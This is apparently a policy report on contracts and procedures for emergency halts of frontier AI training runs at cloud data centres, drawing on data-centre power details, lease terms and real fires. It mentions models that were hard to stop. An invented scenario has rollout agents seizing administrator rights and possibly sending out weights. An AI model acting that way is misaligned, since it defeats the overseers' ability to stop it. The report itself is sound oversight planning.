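Some developers have already trained models across several sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across multiple data centres, which Epoch AI suspects were two to four buildings close together. Google also trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, although Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* could not establish how many there were or how far apart. OpenAI has confirmed that it used multiple clusters to train GPT-4.5. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

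Other methods need much less communication. In DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the groups combine their changes. In the original experiments, on small language models, eight groups matched the results of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later versions send the changes in pieces, so a slow connection never has to carry everything at once.

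This makes a partial halt less effective. At five seconds a step, a site could train for about 42 minutes between exchanges and might not detect until the next one that the other sites had stopped. Cutting the links would also leave each site able to continue training on its own.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the ordinary internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as Grok 4. A developer is therefore unlikely to move a frontier run onto scattered small machines during an emergency. The practical risk is that a developer has already spread the run over several large sites and its halt plan covers only some of them.

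### Whether a frontier run fits in one site

The size of a run that fits in one site depends mainly on power. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips draws about 132 kilowatts, or 1.83 kilowatts per chip with its share of the server. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14 per cent for network switches and other computing equipment, which brings the figure to 2.09 kilowatts. Cooling is extra. The number of chips is then:

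**Chips = power for computing equipment ÷ 2.09 kilowatts**

A site with 950 megawatts for computing equipment could hold about 455,000 of these chips, in some 6,300 racks. If the 950 megawatts also had to cover cooling and other overheads, for which Epoch AI's standard allowance is 40 per cent, the site could hold about 325,000 chips.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed almost exactly this much power, 946 megawatts, for SpaceXAI's Memphis data centre in August 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still used that figure in early November, but Epoch AI has since raised it to 1,246 megawatts. The table applies the formula to Colossus 2 and the Fairwater sites, and includes Epoch AI's estimates in H100 equivalents, the number of older H100 chips that would have the same peak performance.

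| Site | Power for computing | GB200-class chips | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 177,000 | 446,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW | 304,000 | 769,000 |
| Both Fairwater sites | 1,005 MW | 481,000 | 1.22 million |
| Colossus 2, August estimate | 946 MW | 453,000 | 1.11 million |
| Colossus 2, latest estimate | 1,246 MW | 596,000 | 1.48 million |

Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time, so a site listed at 950 megawatts could plausibly hold between 325,000 and 636,000 chips. The analytics company Cleanview estimates that Colossus 2 has roughly 550,000 chips, which fits the latest estimate better than the August one.

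The two Fairwater sites together have less capacity than Colossus 2, so a run that filled both would fit in one existing data centre, though not one of Microsoft's. Whether a run must be spread over two states therefore depends on what the chosen supplier has built as well as on the size of the run.

Leading developers rarely publish the number of chips they use, so whether a 2026 frontier run would fit in one data centre has to be estimated. At 30 per cent of peak performance, a common level in training, the August version of Colossus 2 could perform about 5.7 × 10²⁷ calculations in 100 days. That is roughly 11 times the computation Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, the largest run it knew of when it made its ten-gigawatt sketch. Lee (2025) writes in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that even the half-finished Atlanta site could have done about 70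 runs the size of GPT-4 in the time OpenAI took to train the original.

A 2026 frontier run therefore probably fits in one of the largest sites, if the developer can get most of it. This may change, since Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest run two years later could use about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, well above Colossus 2's current capacity. Fairwater Wisconsin could hold such a run once Microsoft finishes the planned expansion, which Epoch AI expects in 2028.

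"One site" also needs a definition. Epoch AI generally counts buildings less than ten kilometres apart as one data centre if they share an owner or operator. Meta's Prometheus cluster in Ohio connects chips in several buildings, and Meta used the cluster's first stage to train its Muse Wonder models, according to Hardwareluxx's *Meta Prometheus*. Google also wants to treat a whole campus as one system, as Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports. An agreement should list the buildings, because naming only the campus could leave the operator's staff unsure which building to cut off.

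### Copies that leave the site

A developer can keep the main training job in one place and still have the model running in several others, because evaluation teams need copies to test, often on separate clusters. The models OpenAI struggled to stop in July were running in an evaluation.

Reinforcement-learning rollouts are a bigger problem because they need a recent version of the model. The training machines regularly send new weights to each rollout cluster, which therefore holds a nearly current copy. Rollouts are also easier to spread over distant sites than the training job, since separate attempts at a task need little communication, so a developer short of chips would be tempted to move them first. But models can use tools and act on other systems during rollouts, so rollouts should be among the last things to leave the named facilities.

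Backups are less dangerous if the developer keeps them at a storage site without AI chips. A second site of this kind protects the work from a fire, and nobody can run the model there. The developer should still list the backup and keep the decryption keys elsewhere.

Deployed versions are the hardest to confine, because a commercial model may serve customers from many data centres. Stopping a training run does not require the developer to withdraw earlier, finished models. If the emergency revealed a fault that those models shared, the developer might have to withdraw them too, and would then need a much longer list of sites and operators.

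### Several suppliers, several emergency contacts

Anthropic shows how quickly this list can grow. Epoch AI links the company to Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana and lists it as a user of Colossus 2. Anthropic also leases all of Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, and has announced agreements for computing capacity from Google and Microsoft. That makes at least four operators, each with its own emergency staff, contract and way of checking that a request is genuine. Anthropic would have to keep its contacts at each operator up to date and rehearse a halt with each one.

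A single training run would probably need fewer. Amazon and Google use their own chips alongside or instead of Nvidia's, and running one job across different kinds of chip is difficult. So the main job will probably stay with one operator, while the test copies and deployed versions spread to others. Anthropic could keep a short contact list for each run and a longer one for withdrawing a model everywhere.

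Halting a run is also harder when several companies share a site. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and SpaceXAI itself as users of Colossus 2. measuredai, in *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, adds Reflection AI, which signed an agreement in June 2026, and reports that Cursor has run reinforcement-learning training there. Cutting power to a whole building could stop the work of several companies, and an operator may hesitate to do that at the request of one. A list of the racks each customer uses would let the operator cut power only to that company's racks.

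### What concentration costs

The most immediate drawback is delay. Microsoft announced its first Wisconsin facility in May 2024 and brought equipment online almost two years later. Epoch AI reports that American requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months to process. A developer that insists on one large site may have to wait for it while a competitor starts sooner on several smaller ones. A developer that already has a suitable site faces much less delay, but it still gives up the chance to borrow spare chips elsewhere. That flexibility matters because, as Uptime Institute's *Choosing an AI training venue* (2026) points out, training hardware is expensive and its only other use is running models.

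Concentration also gives the operator more power, because a developer with one site cannot easily leave if the operator raises its price or refuses an emergency-cut clause. The operator may also be a competitor, as SpaceXAI is to Anthropic. A developer can keep some bargaining power by using several operators across the company but only one for each run, which avoids making any halt more complicated.

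The risk that one outage will stop the whole run is a weaker objection to keeping it in named data centres than it seems. Microsoft aims for 99.99 per cent power availability in Atlanta, which allows about 53 minutes without power a year. A run that needs two such sites at once would lose about 105 minutes a year if their outages never overlapped. Spreading a run across sites makes it more reliable only if each site can continue without the others, and such a run is also harder to halt.

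Permanent damage is more serious. Epoch AI estimates that Fairwater Atlanta cost $24.1 billion. A fire or attack that destroyed a site like this could leave a developer without suitable hardware for months, even if its backups survived. Spreading the developer's runs over several sites would limit the loss, and each run could still stay at one site.

A list of named facilities that connects a run to specific racks would help a thief find the weights. Epoch AI already publishes satellite images of the largest data centres, so their locations are not secret, but it often cannot tell which developer uses which part of a site. The developer should therefore give each operator only its own part of the list, and keep the full version where its emergency staff can reach it when the company's main systems are down.

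## What a cloud contract lets the operator cut: standard terms and the Colossus 1 lease

A list of racks is useful in an emergency only if the operator has agreed to cut them off when the developer asks. Operators already have broad contractual powers to cut off customers, but they wrote those powers to protect themselves and third parties. The standard terms barely cover a customer that wants its own service cut off.

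### What the standard terms allow

AWS's standard customer agreement, last updated on 1 June (AWS, 2026), lets AWS suspend all or part of a customer's service "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use is a security risk to the service or to anyone else, or could harm other customers, expose AWS to liability or be fraudulent. AWS may also suspend a customer for a serious breach, unpaid bills or insolvency.

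If a model in training started breaking into other companies' computers, AWS could therefore cut it off at once. It would not need the developer's consent, so an intruder who controlled the developer's account could not veto the cutoff. But AWS would have no duty to act, even if the developer asked it to switch off the run. It could agree, refuse, or spend hours consulting its lawyers first.

A developer cannot fix this by sending AWS a letter, because the agreement excludes any terms a customer adds in an order, a questionnaire or correspondence. It would have to ask for the clause in a separately negotiated contract, which a company renting 100,000 chips would almost certainly seek anyway.

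The standard liability terms favour AWS. AWS may keep charging a customer during a suspension and pays no service credits, the refunds customers get for downtime. The agreement rules out claims for lost profits or an unavailable service, and caps AWS's other liability at what the customer paid for the affected service over the previous 12 months. AWS therefore risks little by cutting off a customer in error, which should make it more willing to act on an urgent request. But a developer whose run AWS halted after a forged call could expect very little compensation.

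Google's standard terms are similar, according to ConductAtlas' *Service Suspension and Termination*, a summary by a service that tracks such documents. Google can suspend a customer if it believes their use is risky, if they break the agreement, or if the law requires it. It gives customers more time to make late payments. Under Google Cloud's 2024 terms for its security products, Google could suspend a customer whose payment was more than 14 days late, after seven days' notice. Microsoft's terms for online services have long limited suspensions for misuse to what is reasonably necessary and required notice unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately. None of the three companies is known to offer ordinary customers a clause that obliges it to cut them off on request.

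Suspending an account may not stop everything in it. Google repeatedly suspended SSLMate, a company that manages website security certificates, but CIO Influence reports that one SSLMate customer's connection kept working through every suspension, even though it relied on an account inside the suspended project. A developer should therefore ask the operator to cut specific machines, network links and power, not just to suspend the account.

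The case also shows why an operator might hesitate. eWeek's *Google Criticized for Shutting Down Cloud Account Without Warning* (2018) reported that Google had already had to apologise that year for cutting off a large customer without warning. An engineer on a night shift who remembers such an episode may want a manager's approval before switching off the company's biggest account.

Ordinary support lines are too slow for an emergency halt. AWS has advertised a first response within 15 minutes for the most severe cases under its Enterprise Support plan, as has Google Cloud under Premium Support. Microsoft has advertised one within an hour under its ProDirect plan for Azure. These targets cover only the first reply to the customer, who normally opens the case through the account it may have lost access to.

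### Colossus 1 and the right to "reclaim the compute"

On 6 May 2026, Anthropic announced that it would rent all the computing capacity at Colossus 1, the SpaceX data centre in Memphis, which has over 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts of power. Having a single tenant makes it easier for the operator to cut off computing, because SpaceX could shut off the whole building without stopping another customer's work.

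Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, soon wrote on X that SpaceX reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, reported that the official announcement contained no such clause and that it was unclear whether the contract did. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

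According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), SpaceX told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, that it did not have to file the contracts publicly. Press accounts of Anthropic's October filing give the price and the exit terms but mention no clause about harm. Musk may have been describing a real contract term or an intention to use the ordinary exit clause.

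The length of the lease was also in dispute. SpaceX's stock-market filing of 20 May gave a price of $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Under the terms in the filing, either company could leave with 90 days' notice. About a week later, Musk described a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day right to cancel. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because it "might need it back at some point". The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* interpreted this as 180 days followed by the notice period, and noted that the filing did not mention a six-month term.

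The two versions may be compatible. According to Cape Fear Advisors, the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus in June allowed either company to give notice after the first three months. Three months plus 90 days' notice is about 180 days, so Musk may have been counting to the earliest possible exit.

The companies have since changed the terms. Under the agreements in Anthropic's October filing, neither can give notice until January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports the same terms in the amended filing of 10 November. The lease can run into 2029, but either company could leave the first agreement as early as April 2027. That matters to Anthropic's planning, but leaving takes 90 days' notice, which is too slow for an emergency.

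Colossus 1 was also, at first, mainly for serving customers rather than training models. Anthropic's announcement linked the deal to higher usage limits for its customers, and The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reported that the chips would go primarily to running Claude for subscribers. Cutting the power in May would have interrupted a commercial service and might not have affected any training run. That could change without outsiders noticing, because Anthropic treats its computing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and does not disclose the split between training, research and customers.

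The table compares the cuts available under these arrangements with one that a developer could request.

| Right | Who decides | Grounds | Notice | Must the supplier cut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's standard suspension | AWS | Risk, breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | Immediate | No |
| Musk's stated right to reclaim | SpaceX, presumably | "Harm" to humanity, undefined | Unknown | No |
| Exit from the SpaceX agreements | Either company | None needed | 90 days, once the initial period ends | The lease ends |
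| Cut on request | The developer | None needed | Minutes | Yes |

A supplier with discretion to cut off computing capacity could stop a dangerous run if the developer refused to. But relying on that discretion is a poor emergency plan for the developer, because SpaceX would choose when to cut, which machines to switch off and the conditions for switching them on again. Anthropic could also lose its capacity when nothing was wrong with its model.

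### What the operator can see

An operator can make a cut without understanding the run, but it needs some information to check that the cut worked. According to Heim and colleagues, cloud companies have at least billing records and basic data on how customers use the hardware. They can probably use these to develop ways to tell a large training run from a model serving users, and to estimate how much computing each has used.

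Cloud operators cannot currently verify finer details, such as what data a customer is training on or whether it has run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. AWS promises in its agreement not to look at customers' content except to provide the service or comply with the law.

The coarse information is mostly enough for a requested cut. With a list of racks, the operator can check that the run has stopped on them. It could also look for a large training job starting soon afterwards on other machines under the same account, but it would have to ask whether that job was training the same model.

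Heim and colleagues want operators to keep records that help investigators after an incident. A developer could ask for these records in the same agreement. Logs of power, traffic and machine starts would show when each part of the run really stopped, and an intruder who controlled only the developer's systems could not alter them.

### Who may ask, and how the operator knows

The contract should name the people who may request a cut. Suppose it lists five officers and requires two of them to agree before the operator switches anything off. If each has a 70 per cent chance of answering the phone within five minutes, the officer who makes the request has a 99 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the other four in that time. With three officers on the list, the chance falls to 91 per cent. These figures assume that the officers miss calls independently, but at four in the morning they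 may all be asleep, so it would help to have officers in different time zones.

Software can now imitate voices, so the operator should not rely on recognising one. It is safer to give each officer a token, a small offline device that contains a secret key. The operator's engineer reads out a random number, the officer types it into the token, and the token displays an answer that nobody could work out without the key. The engineer checks the answer on equipment unconnected to the developer's systems. Someone who overheard the call could not reuse the answer, because the next call would use a different number.

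The engineer should then phone a second officer on a number written in the contract, never one the caller supplies. The officer's phone should not share a login with the training cluster, because anyone who has taken over the cluster might then be able to answer the call.

The risk of forged requests is a serious objection to the whole arrangement, since a saboteur could easily use one to stop a competitor's run. At June's price of $1.25 billion a month, shutting off everything Anthropic rented from SpaceX would have wasted about $1.7 million an hour. At the $3.1 billion a month Anthropic expects to pay once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, it would waste about $4.2 million an hour.

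More checks would reduce this risk but take time. During five minutes of checking, a ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer out 375 gigabytes, nearly a fifth of a two-terabyte set of weights.

The best compromise is to require less proof for the milder step. One officer with a valid token should be enough to close the outside network, because training can continue for a while and the operator can quickly reopen the links if the call proves false. Switching off the machines should require two officers. This works well for a training cluster, but closing the outside network on machines that serve customers causes an outage, so a developer that mixes training with serving customers might want two officers for both steps.

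### Which machines, in what order, and how fast

The operator and the developer should hold the same numbered version of the rack list and update it whenever the run moves, because such lists go out of date quickly. Anthropic's May announcement covered over 220,000 chips at Colossus 1, but by 12 June SpaceX's prospectus described about 325,000 chips across two sites, according to Cape Fear Advisors. An operator using the May list in June could have left about a third of the chips running.

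AWS already promises not to move a customer's content out of the regions the customer selects, except where the law requires it. For the listed racks, the developer could also ask for advance notice of any move.

The contract should also fix the order of the cut. A sensible default for a run that uses reinforcement learning is:

1. Close the outside network at every site.
2. Lock the stored checkpoints.
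3. Switch off the machines running rollouts.
4. Switch off the training machines at all sites together, so that the job cannot restart at one of them.

The developer might ask the operator to leave a few isolated machines on, because investigators may need the data in their memory. The developer should decide this in advance, since an engineer can't easily judge which evidence matters during an emergency.

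An older Google partner contract, in Law Insider's *Emergency Security Issues Sample Clauses*, limits emergency suspensions to "the minimum extent required". This limit protects a customer when the operator acts on its own judgment. In a requested cut, the limit could do harm, because an engineer might leave machines running that look harmless from outside but hold active copies of the model. The contract should let the engineer decide only whether the callers passed the checks.

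The contract could require the operator to close the outside network within five minutes and switch off every listed machine within 15. The clock should start when the operator's phone rings, so that time spent on identity checks counts towards both limits. The operator might reasonably want longer for machines that its staff have to switch off by hand, and a drill would show how much longer they need.

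### Who holds the checkpoints, and who pays

The operator owns the disks, so it can lock the checkpoints even if an intruder controls the developer's account. Nobody can then read, change or delete the files until the developer gives a separate, authenticated order. The lock should come early in the cut, because someone with administrator rights could otherwise copy the weights to another machine or destroy the developer's work.

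Deletion should never be part of the emergency request. If it were, a forged call would destroy the developer's whole run instead of wasting a few hours' rent. The contract should also protect the files if the relationship breaks down. AWS normally keeps a former customer's content for 30 days after an agreement ends, but it doesn't promise to do so when it ends the agreement over a breach or a security risk.

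The simplest payment rule is that the developer keeps paying its normal rent during a cut. Large contracts may already work this way. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable unless a serious breach goes uncorrected, and that Anthropic must pay for capacity it does not use. A supplier on these terms would lose no rent by switching off the machines.

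The contract should also release the operator from liability for acting on a forged request if it followed the procedure. Without that release, the operator's lawyers would want to add checks. If the operator skips the call-back, it should bear the cost.

If the operator refuses a halt request, the developer needs a stronger remedy than a refund. The contract could define failure to carry out a valid request as a serious breach, which would let the developer leave an agreement it otherwise could not cancel. No court could act within 15 minutes, so the clause would mainly encourage the operator to prepare for such requests.

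### Who may order a restart

Restarting should be harder than stopping, because an intruder who failed to prevent the cut may try to reverse it. The developer could require approval from two officers in different parts of the company, at least one from outside the team training the model. It would also help to bar anyone from cancelling a cut request for the first hour. At the July price for 100,000 H100 chips, a false alarm would then cost at least $519,000 in rent.

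The hold is partly a safeguard against the developer's own management. A safety officer might request a cut at night, and an executive with a launch date might then phone the operator to cancel it. Under an ordinary contract, the operator would probably follow the more senior person. A written hold gives the operator's engineer a reason to refuse and the developer an hour to find out what happened.

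The hold protects against haste and panic, but it could not restrain a determined company for long. The developer and the operator can change their contract whenever they both agree, and after the hour a chief executive could pressure the officers or replace them. Only the law or an independent party could stop a developer that wants to keep a dangerous run going.

The operator's own interests matter most at the restart. Google and Amazon invest in Anthropic, supply it and compete with it. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that such overlapping roles can create incentives that differ from its own, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026). An investor might be slow to carry out a cut that could become public and lower the value of its Anthropic shares.

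A rival has the opposite incentive. SpaceX trains Grok, which competes with Claude, so it might carry out the cut promptly and then delay the restart, for example by spending a week on unnecessary checks of the machines. It also told the SEC that it could easily give Anthropic's capacity to other customers or use it for its own models if the agreements ended. The contract should therefore set a deadline for the operator to restore power after a valid restart order, and forbid it to use the machines for anything else in the meantime. It should also limit news of the emergency to the staff who carry out the cut, since a competitor could profit from knowing that a run had failed.

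### Binding landlords and subcontractors

The agreement does not bind the operator's landlord, so the operator has to put matching duties into its lease, specifying who will answer the phone, which breakers they will open and how quickly. The developer should also ask for a short direct agreement with the landlord, so it can still request a power cut if the operator's staff do not answer.

According to Google Cloud's documentation for resellers, a reseller can suspend a customer's service through Google's console or software interface, and the customer must work with the reseller to lift the suspension. A second company can therefore already cut off service without using the customer's account. But a developer that rents through a reseller would need the reseller's emergency staff to be available for the restart as well.

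Some developers are taking over part of the operator's role. Anthropic leases chips itself and places them in dedicated data centres that other companies run for it, under a strategy called Anthropic Direct, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. This lets Anthropic negotiate directly with the company that controls the building, but it could also weaken the second switch. If Anthropic's own software manages the chips, the company running the building may be able to stop them only by cutting power. The hosting contract should therefore at least give that company access to the management controllers and the outside network.

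### An invented call

This example is invented, and its timings are guesses. A developer is training a model on 108,000 GB200 chips in 1,500 racks across two sites. The cloud operator owns North, which has 1,000 racks, and leases South, which has 500, from a landlord. Rollouts run on 300 of the racks. The contract uses the five-minute and 15-minute deadlines described above.

At 02:10, the developer's monitoring shows that agents in the rollouts have gained administrator rights. The duty officer ends the job. Her console lists it as stopped, but new alerts keep arriving, so she decides she cannot trust the console.

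| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 02:14 | The duty officer rings the operator's emergency line from a phone outside the company's systems |
| 02:15 | The engineer reads out a number, and she gives the correct answer from her token |
| 02:16 | The engineer closes the outside network at both sites and blocks the developer's account from starting machines |
| 02:17 | A colleague locks the checkpoints while the engineer rings a second officer, who does not answer |
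| 02:19 | A third officer answers, passes the token check and confirms the order to switch off the machines |
| 02:20 | Staff at North and South join the call and read back the version number of the rack list |
| 02:21 | Both sites switch off the rollout racks through the management controllers |
| 02:23 | Both sites switch off the training racks |
| 02:27 | North reports all its racks off, but 12 of South's 500 do not respond |
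| 02:28 | The landlord's technician goes to open the breakers for the 12 racks |
| 02:36 | The last rack loses power |
| 02:39 | The operator confirms from power and network readings that nothing on the list is running |
| 02:55 | An executive at the developer calls to cancel the cut, and the engineer refuses and records the call |

The operator meets the five-minute deadline with three minutes to spare but misses the other by seven minutes, because a technician has to walk to 12 racks. The delay at South does limited damage, since the agents lost their outside connection at 02:16. If the landlord had not agreed to help, the operator would have had to find someone with authority over the breakers in the middle of the night, while 864 chips kept running.

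The missed call at 02:17 causes a two-minute delay. If closing the network had also required two officers, the agents would have stayed connected until at least 02:19, long enough to send out another 225 gigabytes at ten gigabits per second.

The contract's hold lasts an hour after the last power cut, until 03:36. Suppose investigators then need until 08:36 to find out how the agents gained their rights, and two officers order a restart that brings the run back within minutes. The machines will have been idle for a little over six hours. At AWS's July list price of $10.582 per chip-hour, the idle time costs about $7.1 million. With a checkpoint every 30 minutes, the expected loss of training work adds just under $300,000, bringing the total to about $7.4 million.

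## Cutting power to a building: the Strasbourg fire and other sudden losses

In the invented call, the landlord's technician had to cut power to only 12 racks by hand. If the management controllers had failed at both sites, the operator would have had to cut power to entire buildings. Engineers design data centres to keep running through a power failure, so switching one off on purpose is difficult. No developer is known to have stopped a training run this way, so the best evidence comes from two fires and a series of grid disturbances.

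### From the grid to the rack

Electricity arrives at a data centre at high voltage, and transformers lower the voltage. The electricity then passes through the switchgear, a bank of large breakers that connects the building to the grid or to its own generators, and through the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) with its batteries. Distribution units then split the supply between rows of racks, and power strips or metal bars inside each rack feed the machines.

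If someone opens the breaker where the grid feed enters, or the grid operator disconnects the site remotely, the control system responds as it would to a blackout. The batteries take over at once, the generators start, and the machines keep computing until the fuel runs out. BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the French industrial accident investigators' report on the Strasbourg fire, lists three steps for making a data centre electrically safe: cutting the main supply, disabling the generators and discharging the batteries.

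It is quicker to open the breakers below the UPS, because no backup supply normally lies between them and the chips.

| Where staff cut the power | What happens to the machines |
|---|---|
| Grid feed only | They run on batteries, then on generators |
| Grid feed, with the generators disabled | They run until the batteries are empty |
| UPS output | They stop at once, unless the racks have their own batteries |
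| Distribution unit | One group of racks stops at once, with the same exception |
| Rack | One rack stops |

The exception matters because some operators put small batteries in the racks instead of large ones in a central room. Central UPS units typically handle two to five megawatts each and rack-mounted ones three to four kilowatts, according to the *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. A 100-megawatt data centre would therefore need 20 to 50 central units or at least 25,000 rack-mounted ones. Nobody could switch off that many by hand in an emergency, so the operator would need a command that reaches all of them.

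A third design uses a flywheel instead of batteries. The spinning flywheel drives a generator for a few seconds while a diesel engine starts, so to shut off the building's power, staff have to stop the engine as well as cut the grid feed.

An emergency power-off button combines these steps. It sends a signal that opens the breakers below the UPS, usually for one room, and often stops the cooling too. The machines lose power before they can save their work. But many buildings have no such button. Data Center Dynamics (2022), a trade publication, was told that data centres commonly lack an obvious cut-off switch because someone might trip it by mistake. A developer should ask the operator whether a button exists, which breakers it opens and when staff last tested it.

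### Strasbourg: 92 minutes to make the site safe

On 10 March 2021, a fire destroyed one of the four data centres that the French cloud company OVHcloud was running at its Strasbourg site. The fire started almost simultaneously in an uninterruptible power supply and in the batteries connected to it, which were in a separate room. Firefighters could not safely use large amounts of water until the power was off. The order to cut the supply went out at 00:58, a minute before the firefighters arrived.

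| Time | Event | Time from the order |
|---|---|---|
| 00:35 | Fire alarm | 23 min before |
| 00:58 | Order to cut the site's power | – |
| 01:13 | OVHcloud cuts backup power to the burning building, SBG2 | 15 min |
| 01:27 | The local grid company's team arrives | 29 min |
| 01:28 | OVHcloud cuts backup power to the other three buildings | 30 min |
| 01:50 | The grid company disconnects the site from an upstream substation | 52 min |
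| 02:14 | Firefighters still find current in SBG2 | 1 h 16 min |
| 02:30 | Investigators' estimate of when the site became electrically safe | 1 h 32 min |
| 03:28 | No current left anywhere on the site | 2 h 30 min |

BEA-RI gives both of the last two times without fully reconciling them. The fire service's report uses the later one, so Data Center Dynamics puts the delay at nearly three hours from the start of the fire. By either time, the site would have badly missed the 15-minute deadline proposed for operator-side cuts. After 15 minutes, OVHcloud had cut the backup supply to one building, but the grid was still feeding all four.

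The investigators found several causes. The site had no easily reached main cut-off. The generators were set to start automatically whenever the grid supply failed, even during a fire, so OVHcloud's staff had to disable them before anyone cut the grid supply. The batteries then kept supplying power for about 20 minutes, and the lack of precise information about how long they would last caused further difficulty.

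Ownership also slowed the response. Before the grid company's team reached the site, responders asked whether the company could work on the substation feeding SBG2. The company refused because OVHcloud owned it. When the team arrived, the fire made it too dangerous to cut the power at the substation, so 23 minutes later the company remotely disconnected the whole site from further upstream.

Some of the delay came from the fire itself, because electric arcs more than a metre long kept firefighters out of the power room. OVHcloud also had only two technicians and a guard on site that night, and had to call in electrical specialists. In an AI emergency, the operator's electricians could probably walk straight to the switchgear, but the generators, the batteries and the question of who owned the breakers would still slow them down.

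The fire injured nobody, but it destroyed SBG2 and four of the 12 rooms in the building next door. At the worst point, about 3.6 million websites were offline. OVHcloud expected the fire to cost about €105 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. Some customers lost their data permanently because their backups were in the same building. BEA-RI blamed the damage on the building's design, a shortage of water and the lack of automatic extinguishers, as well as the slow power cut.

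Several customers reported that services kept running well into the early hours of the morning while the building burned, and a training job could have done the same.

In its reply to the investigators, OVH (2022) described new emergency procedures and clearer documents showing firefighters how to cut the power. It was also working on remote cut-offs for separate zones, so that an emergency in one zone would not take down customers in the others. Zones like these would suit an emergency halt well if their boundaries matched the developer's rack list.

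### Daejeon: one room burns and 709 systems stop

The National Information Resources Service (NIRS) runs a data centre in Daejeon that many South Korean ministries and agencies share. On 26 September 2025, a fire broke out there while workers were replacing lithium batteries in a fifth-floor computer room, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*.

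The fire destroyed that room, which held 96 government computer systems, but 709 systems stopped working (the government first counted 647). Red Hot Cyber's *A single data center on fire, an entire country in digital blackout* (2025) reports that staff shut off hundreds of the systems outside the room to prevent further damage. Daejeon is therefore the closest of these cases to a deliberate power cut to a whole building.

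Recovery was slow even for systems the fire had not touched. The Asia Business Daily's *Full-Scale Fire Recovery Underway... Government to Sequentially Restart NIRS Computer Systems (Comprehensive)* reported that two days after the fire, staff had restarted over half of the network equipment and nearly all the main security devices. They then planned to restart, one after another, the 551 systems that were not directly damaged, and check each one. By 8 October, only 167 systems were back, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government Network Restoration Rate at 25.8%... 167 Systems Recovered* (2025). Even if all 167 were among the 551, 384 undamaged systems were still down 12 days after the fire.

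Half of the 709 systems were working after 21 days. The last ones returned on 30 December, 95 days after the fire, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Those last systems had moved to a cloud service at another centre in Daegu.

A training cluster should restart much faster than this because it runs one job on thousands of nearly identical machines, while Daejeon's ministries had hundreds of different programs that each needed their own checks. But the other customers in a shared data centre may be more like those ministries. If an operator cut power to the whole building to stop one run, the AI developer might be training again the next day while those customers were still repairing their services.

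Those neighbours could include hospitals or emergency services. BEA-RI points out that cutting off a data centre ends service for thousands of users, some of vital importance. The neighbours would probably bear much of the loss, because standard cloud terms such as AWS's rule out claims for lost profits. A developer that wants to be able to cut power to a building should therefore rent the whole building.

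### Virginia: losing 1,500 megawatts in seconds

A large cut can also disturb the power grid outside the building, where generation has to match demand from moment to moment. When a large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators speed up slightly and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines.

On 10 July 2024, equipment failed on a 230-kilovolt line, and the line's automatic controls repeatedly tried to reconnect it. This caused six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal during the faults, and data centres in Virginia with a combined demand of about 1,500 megawatts disconnected from the grid.

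The computers kept running because the data centres had switched to their backup supplies. The utility's equipment had disconnected none of them. Many used a control that moves the building to backup power after three voltage dips in a minute and keeps it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. At that moment, grid demand fell by about 1,260 megawatts, and it did not return for hours.

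The frequency reached 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 per cent above normal, and operators lowered it by disconnecting capacitor banks, devices that support voltage when demand is high. NERC judged that neither rise had threatened reliability, but warned that the risk would grow with the size of such losses.

These losses have since grown. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of demand left the grid in Virginia after a single line failed, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. The first wave, of 2,970 megawatts, raised the voltage so much that data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts disconnected. PJM brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability.

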